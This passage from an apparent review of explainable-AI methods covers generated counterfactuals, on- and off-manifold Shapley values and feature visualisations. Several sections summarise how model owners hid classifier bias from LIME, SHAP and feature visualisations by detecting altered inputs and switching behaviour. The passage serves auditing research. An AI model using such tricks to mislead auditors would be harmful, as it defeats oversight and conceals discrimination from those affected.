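At k = 0.5, the features lie on the boundary, and at k = 1 they reach the mirror image of the starting point. A generator then produces an image for any k. Just past the boundary, the changes to handwritten digits were small but visible. For most of the clothing examples and for a blood cell, the image was an adversarial example, with no meaningful visible change. Visible traits of the target class appeared as k approached 1.

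Chowdhury and colleagues criticise other methods for relying on generators that ignore the classifier's own features. Their method, Mirror-CFE, improves on this by using only the classifier to choose target features, but it still needs a generator to turn those features into an image. That generator is trained with a discriminator that rewards realism, and it takes fine detail from the classifier's earlier layers because the final features are not enough for a sharp image. The team measured faithfulness by comparing the target features with those the classifier computed from the finished image. They reported this only for Mirror-CFE because the other methods don't specify target features, so the measure cannot show that Mirror-CFE is more faithful than they are.

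On MNIST, Mirror-CFE and C3LT, an earlier GAN-based method, both reached the target class every time. After the team blurred the pictures slightly, 99% of Mirror-CFE's early counterfactuals still had the target label, compared with 79% of C3LT's, so Mirror-CFE's changes evidently depend less on fine pixel patterns. But its clothing pictures also kept their label 99% of the time after blurring, including pictures of the kind the team had called adversarial. Passing the blur test therefore doesn't mean a person can see what changed.

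### Swapping the generator

The most direct way to find out what a generator contributes is to replace it while keeping the classifier, the original images and the search procedure the same. Any change in the explanations must then come from the generator. Recent comparisons come close, but they swap whole methods, which differ in their search procedures as well as their generators.

Sevellec and colleagues used three methods to explain the same fixed classifier of colour photographs. With FastDiME, a diffusion method, 16% of the counterfactuals reached the target class, compared with 99% for C3LT and 100% for CounterFlow. Researchers call this percentage validity, although it doesn't measure whether people recognise the image. Someone who had used only FastDiME might have concluded that the classifier's answers were hard to change.

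In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) took 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions that two fixed medical classifiers, one for each kind of image, had labelled healthy. They tried to change the label with a GAN, a diffusion model and their own method, which uses no generator, and compared the results.

For both classifiers, the GAN's counterfactuals were far more alike than the original images. Kelly and colleagues think the GAN had learned to turn every image into nearly the same diseased one, though shortcuts in the classifiers may have made this worse. The diffusion model's counterfactuals for skin lesions were also unusually alike, but those for brain scans were more varied than the originals. Both methods used the same brain-scan classifier, so the classifier alone cannot explain why the GAN's scans were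 less varied than the originals and the diffusion model's were more varied.

The study's own method finds the most similar image that the classifier labels diseased and identifies the pixels that are enough to produce that label. It then shifts a small patch of the healthy image towards those pixel values until the label changes. This changed the label for 85% of brain scans while altering the image only slightly, by a standard measure of visual similarity. The result still depends on the other image as well as the classifier, because that image supplies the pixel values and the patch's position. The study also had no planted flaw, so it shows that the methods disagree but not which one is right.

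A stronger design would test two classifiers with each of two generators. With Joshi and colleagues' generator, gender changed in about 17% of faces for the ordinary classifier and 43% for the biased one. Suppose a second generator gave 5% and 31%. The biased classifier would be 26 points higher with either generator, which would be good evidence of a real difference between the classifiers. But each classifier's figure would differ by 12 points between generators, so neither figure alone would be a reliable measure of the classifier. If the second generator instead gave 20% for both classifiers, the apparent bias would depend on the choice of generator.

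### The case for generators

The main argument for generators is that people need to understand an explanation to use it. The Wachter image in the example of the 9 shows that the classifier is fragile, but not what it has learned a 7 looks like. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) makes this case, arguing that adversarial changes exploit a model's weaknesses without altering anything people would recognise as a concept. Olson and colleagues' results support this argument, since people learned more from imperfect generated frames than from real ones.

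Critics reply that the part of an explanation people can understand may come from the generator rather than the model. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) lists visual artefacts, missing objects and inherited biases among generators' problems. Its method edits a model's internal representation of an image instead of generating a new image. This avoids the generator's artefacts, but people then have to understand the change without seeing it in a picture.

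Defenders can also point out that the label a classifier gives a finished picture is evidence about the classifier, whoever drew the picture. When Joshi and colleagues gradually turned a 5 into a 7, their digit classifier labelled some of the images in between as 8s, although they already looked like 7s to a person. The classifier made that mistake, even though a generator drew the images. Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, found that this kind of evidence can reveal more than accuracy does. When they replaced only a model's final classification layer and kept its internal representation fixed, accuracy stayed about the same, but the counterfactuals changed, including whether a small change could alter the model's answer at all.

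This defence is right about the model's answer, but it doesn't establish why the model gave it. If a counterfactual changes a person's hair, apparent gender and background together, the new label shows only that the combination was enough to change the answer. Joshi and colleagues noticed that their biased classifier led to larger changes in the background than in the hair. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) proposes limiting the edit to a chosen region, which reduces the number of possible causes.

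A researcher can also test the changed features separately. If there are three, combining the original and changed versions of each gives eight pictures. If the label changes in all four pictures with the new background and in none of the others, the classifier was responding to the background, even if the counterfactual looks like a convincing change of hair colour.

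## Should an explanation use inputs off the data manifold?

Changing an input's features separately can help show which ones a model uses, but it can also create combinations that never occur in real data. Faculty's *Why you should care about on-manifold explanations* (2020) gives the example of data on drivers' ages and years of driving experience. A program that keeps a driver's age at 20 and draws the experience at random from other drivers might produce a 20-year-old who has been driving for 21 years.

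Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should include a model's answer for such a driver. Some argue that the answer is irrelevant, because the model will never be used on a driver like that, and that the model's owner can easily manipulate the answer. Others argue that only such inputs can show which of two linked features the model uses. Generators are part of the dispute because one trained on data about real drivers would fill in a believable number of years instead.

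### Shapley values with and without realistic inputs

Much of the argument concerns *Shapley values*, which divide a model's output among its input features. The idea comes from game theory, where it divides a team's earnings among the players. For any set S of features, let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in S keep their actual values and the rest vary. The Shapley value of feature i is the average change in v when i joins the set, taken over every order in which the n features could join:

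φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. With two features, the first one gets

φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

The dispute is about how the remaining features should vary. *Off-manifold* (or interventional) Shapley values draw these features from the data regardless of the values of the features in S. *On-manifold* (or conditional, or observational) Shapley values draw them only from cases that match those values.

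Suppose two features x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data and have mean 0, and we want to explain a model's output for the input (1, 1). The table compares two models, f = x₁ and g = 101x₁ − 100x₂.

| Model and method | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | Credit for x₁ | Credit for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f, off-manifold | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| f, on-manifold | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
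| g, off-manifold | 0 | 101 | −100 | 1 | 101 | −100 |
| g, on-manifold | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ |

The off-manifold values match the models' formulas, but the on-manifold values are the same for both models, because g equals f + 100(x₁ − x₂) and the added term is zero on all real data. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, show that any two models that give the same outputs on real data get the same on-manifold explanation. They consider this an advantage, since the two models behave identically in practice.

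It stops being an advantage when the link between the features breaks. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are readings from two sensors that have always agreed, and the second drifts from 1 to 0.9. The output of f stays at 1, but the output of g jumps to 11. The developers could not have discovered this by testing any number of realistic samples, because a perfect generator would never have produced two different readings.

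### The case for breaking the links

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend off-manifold inputs with a causal argument. A driver's real age and experience are linked, but anyone can type a different age into a program without changing the experience. They argue that researchers should measure an input's contribution by setting that input themselves and letting the others vary as usual. The result describes the program, so it doesn't matter whether any real driver fits the numbers. By this standard, on-manifold values are wrong because they give x₂ half the credit for the output of f, which doesn't depend on x₂.

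The argument also applies to SHAP, a widely used software package for calculating Shapley values. Its designers aimed for on-manifold values and used off-manifold ones as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the off-manifold values were the right ones to calculate.

They also compared the two methods on linear models and found that off-manifold values came closer to the correct answer. But they defined the correct answer as the feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean. For a linear model, that is exactly the off-manifold Shapley value, so the other method could not have come closer.

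### The case for realistic inputs

Critics reply that a model's output is unreliable where it had no training data. Hooker and Mentch (2019) studied this problem for permutation importance in *Please Stop Permuting Features*. This popular measure shuffles one feature's values among the examples and records how much the model's accuracy falls. They point out that if a model takes both gender and pregnancy as inputs, shuffling would test its responses to pregnant men as often as to pregnant women.

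In their simplest test, the outcome depended only on x₁, but x₂ was strongly correlated with x₁. They trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, on 200 examples at a time. Shuffling x₂ created combinations far from any training example, such as a high x₁ with a low x₂. Many trees relied on x₂ for those combinations, so x₂ appeared to matter. In a larger simulation, random forests and neural networks ranked two correlated features above three others that had the same effect on the outcome. When the features were independent, the rankings were correct.

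The shuffled examples correctly showed that the forests depend on x₂ in those empty regions, but they were misleading about the outcome, which doesn't depend on x₂. Someone studying the outcome would want to exclude the forests' dependence on x₂, while someone worried about unusual inputs would want to know about it.

Hooker and Mentch recommend drawing a feature's new values to fit the other features, or retraining the model without the feature's information. In data on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked as important under the usual measure but quite unimportant when they shuffled it and trained a new model, probably because other features carried much of the same information. Retraining shows how well a model can do without temperature, but not how much the original model relied on it. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues,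 2026) proposes three restricted methods that reduce or eliminate the extrapolation.

Frye and colleagues tested explanations of a model that detects outliers. In ordinary examples, all 20 features were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. They counted an explanation as wrong unless it gave those five features the most credit. Off-manifold explanations were wrong a quarter of the time with very little noise and two-thirds of the time with the most noise. On-manifold explanations were wrong far less often. The off-manifold method mixed features from different examples, which created new outliers and distorted the averages.

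This test favours the other side, because the team based the right answer on how it had made the data. With little noise, a detector could find every outlier just by comparing the first feature with the seventh. An explanation faithful to that detector would credit the seventh feature, and the test would mark it wrong.

### Hiding a biased model

A model's owner can exploit the difference between real and altered inputs. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further, penalizing any change in its prediction when they altered only the person's recorded sex. The new model made the same predictions as the old one for 98.5% of people, but its off-manifold value for sex fell to zero. The on-manifold values, calculated by filling in missing features with a VAE, were similar for both models.

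Zero is a fair answer if an auditor asks whether the model still uses the entry for sex, but it is misleading if the question is whether predictions still differ between men and women, because other entries can carry much of the same information.

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) hid classifiers' bias from two popular explanation tools. LIME, one of these tools, makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's answers and fits a simple linear model to them. The researchers started with classifiers that used only a sensitive feature, such as one that labelled only African American defendants as likely to reoffend. They then trained a detector to tell real records from altered ones. The combined system sent real records to the biased classifier and altered records to a harmless one that relied on a different feature.

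The table shows how often the explanation ranked the harmless feature first instead of the sensitive one. The last column shows how often the system built to fool SHAP made the same decision as the original biased classifier on real records.

| Data | Sensitive feature | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Decisions unchanged (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants in Florida | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
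| Crime in US communities | White share of population | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The systems built to fool LIME made the same predictions as the biased classifiers on every real record, so they would have discriminated against defendants just as much. SHAP was harder to fool. When the harmless classifier used two features instead of one, the attack displaced race as the top-ranked feature in only 67% of SHAP's explanations for the defendants.

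The trick depends on a detector that can tell altered records from real ones. When Slack and colleagues used one that couldn't, both tools again ranked race as the most important feature. Realistic alterations should therefore make the deception much harder, and later researchers have used a GAN designed for tables to protect LIME in this way. But an owner who knew which generator the auditor used could train a new detector on its samples. Some models can already detect traces in generated portraits, so a generator would need to leave very few traces to be safe.

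Realistic alterations also have a drawback for the auditor. If race is correlated with a defendant's criminal record, an on-manifold explanation can attribute a decision partly to race even when the model uses only the criminal record. It can show that decisions are correlated with race, but not whether the model uses the entry for race.

### Do generators make better replacements?

On-manifold values depend on how the missing features relate to the known ones, and *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) lists the difficulty of estimating this relationship as a disadvantage. Frye and colleagues measured the estimation error on a drug-use survey with ten yes-or-no features, which was simple enough for them to calculate the lowest possible error, 0.0436. Filling in features at random gave an error of 0.0634, and a VAE reduced it to 0.0536, about half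 of the possible improvement. A network trained to predict the probed model's average output directly from the known features reduced it to 0.0441. A generator is therefore not always the best way to keep an explanation on the manifold.

The usual way to remove a region from an image is to paint it black or grey. In *POMELO*, Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger (2026) replaced this step in LIME with generators that make realistic changes to the whole picture. They tested the method on a classifier of celebrities' hair colour and measured how far the altered portraits were from real ones in a network's internal features.

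| Images | Distance from real portraits |
|---|---|
| Unaltered test portraits | 413 |
| Altered by a normalizing flow (a generator that can also run exactly in reverse) | 398 |
| Altered by a diffusion model | 415 |
| Regions painted grey | 611 |
| Small photographs of animals and vehicles | 640 |
| Regions painted black | 717 |

By this measure, a photograph of a lorry was closer to a real portrait than a portrait with black patches was. The patches also biased the classifier towards "black hair", so an explanation based on them would partly describe the effect of the patches themselves.

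The explanations made with generators overlapped better with the regions that people had marked as relevant, which makes them more plausible but not necessarily more faithful to the model. Ademi and colleagues acknowledge that their method explains "the model and the underlying data distribution together". If every blond celebrity had blue eyes, they write, the generator would change hair and eyes together and the explanation would highlight both. The explanation would highlight the eyes even if the classifier used only hair.

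A common test of faithfulness removes the pixels that an explanation ranks highest and measures how quickly the classifier's confidence falls. The explanation methods tended to do best when the test filled in the removed pixels the same way they did. The ranking therefore depended largely on how the test filled in the pixels, and the test could not settle which explanations were best.

### Do realistic paths help?

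*Integrated gradients*, another popular method, gradually turns a reference image, usually an all-black one, into the photograph being explained. At each step, it multiplies each pixel's change by the classifier's gradient for that pixel, and it adds up these products to get the pixel's credit. The usual path is a straight line, which passes through unnaturally dark versions of the photograph. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) instead uses a generator to choose the path, and reports that the resulting explanations are spatially coherent.

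Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, noticed that such methods change both the starting image and the path, so it is unclear which change helps. They tested the two changes separately on three collections of photographs and two classifiers. In the table, the "deletion" test removes the highest-ranked pixels, so a lower score is better. The "insertion" test adds those pixels to a blank image, so a higher score is better.

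| Starting image | Path | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Straight | 0.264 | 0.277 |
| Noise calculated by a flow-matching model | The generator's own | 0.136 | 0.335 |
| Noise calculated by a diffusion model | The generator's own | 0.156 | 0.320 |
| One image of random noise | Straight | 0.127 | 0.347 |
| 16 images of random noise, averaged results | Straight | 0.090 | 0.458 |

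A straight path from random noise did at least as well as either generator, so most of the generators' advantage over the black image probably came from the new starting point. When Kavak and Wachinger straightened the diffusion model's paths without changing their endpoints, the explanations improved in 33 of 48 comparisons and got worse in 3. Straightening the flow-matching model's paths improved the explanations in 10 comparisons and made them worse in 13.

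Both tests fill the gaps with the average colour of the dataset. Random noise also averages to a mid-grey, so it may have benefited from the kind of match Ademi and colleagues found. Such a match can't fully account for the results, because the 16 noise images also did best on a test that involves no filling, which checks whether an explanation changes when researchers ask about a different class. The experiments didn't include methods that use VAEs to choose the path.

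### Are feature visualisations processed like photographs?

A *feature visualisation* is a synthetic image that strongly activates one unit of a network, such as the output for "cat". Researchers make these images by activation maximisation and use them to illustrate what the unit detects. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the image classifier Inception-V1 processes them the same way as photographs.

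If a visualisation for "cat" shows the features a classifier uses to recognise cats, it should activate mostly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. The team measured this similarity on a scale where 1 is typical of two photographs from the same class and 0 is typical of photographs from different classes. Through the first two-thirds of the network, the visualisations scored close to 0. In those layers, a "cat" visualisation resembled a photograph of a pizza about as much as a photograph of a cat. The similarity rose in the last third, but this is weak evidence for the visualisations because they had been directly optimised to activate the final layer.

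Geirhos and colleagues also showed that a developer can fake visualisations with a trick much like the one that fooled LIME. They added a detector to the network that distinguished visualisations from photographs with 99.49% accuracy, and switched the unit's behaviour accordingly. They could make the visualisations show anything, including the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another method that needs no detector, they made all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly identical visualisations without changing the network's accuracy.

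Even without any manipulation, a visualisation shows only where a unit's response is highest. The team proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing the inputs that produce the highest and lowest responses isn't enough to predict whether the response to another image will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. They recommend using visualisations to explore ideas but not to confirm them. The goldfish experiment by Kıral and colleagues used synthetic images in this way. The images suggested that colour mattered, and recoloured photographs confirmed it.

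The visualisations in this study came from direct optimisation, so images from a trained generator might do better. Researchers could check this with the same layer-by-layer comparison of activations before they use generated images in place of photographs.

### Which purposes favour which inputs?

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on the explanation's purpose. In one experiment, they trained a model to predict whether borrowers would default on a loan. They ranked each applicant's features by off-manifold and by on-manifold Shapley values, then replaced up to ten features with average values in the order of each ranking. Following the off-manifold ranking reduced the predicted risk far more. An on-manifold ranking can lead applicants to change a feature the model ignores, so it is a poor guide for people who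 want a different decision.

In another experiment, they looked for the genes that affect patients' response to a drug, using real measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with leukaemia and a simulated response that depended on 40 of them. Their model tended to use one gene from a group of correlated genes and ignore the rest. On-manifold values spread the credit across each group and recovered more of the 40 genes, but took six hours to calculate. A different model, which spread its weights across correlated genes, worked about as well with off-manifold values and took seconds to train.

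*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly recommends off-manifold values for debugging and for studying a model's mechanism, and on-manifold values for measuring how well a feature predicts the outcome in real data.

On-manifold values also help find stand-ins for a sensitive feature. When Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict mortality without body mass index, on-manifold values still assigned credit to the index because it was correlated with features the model did use. An auditor could use the same effect to check whether a lending model relies on stand-ins for race after its developer removes race from the inputs. Chen and colleagues note that checking which features are correlated with race can also reveal these stand-ins.

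Predicting how a model will behave in new conditions requires inputs that separate features that always appeared together in training. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model whose training data mention only male doctors and no other men. If one of its neurons makes it choose the masculine form in Spanish, that neuron might detect either doctors or men. The training data can't distinguish these possibilities, but a sentence about a female doctor would.

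That sentence is off the manifold of the training data but ordinary in the real world. A 20-year-old with 21 years of driving experience is also off the manifold, but an insurance model will never encounter one because no such driver can exist. For a model in use, the most informative inputs are those that break a correlation in the training data in a way that could really happen, such as the female doctor or the drifting sensor. A generator trained on the same data as the probed model is unlikely to produce them, so researchers may have to construct them.
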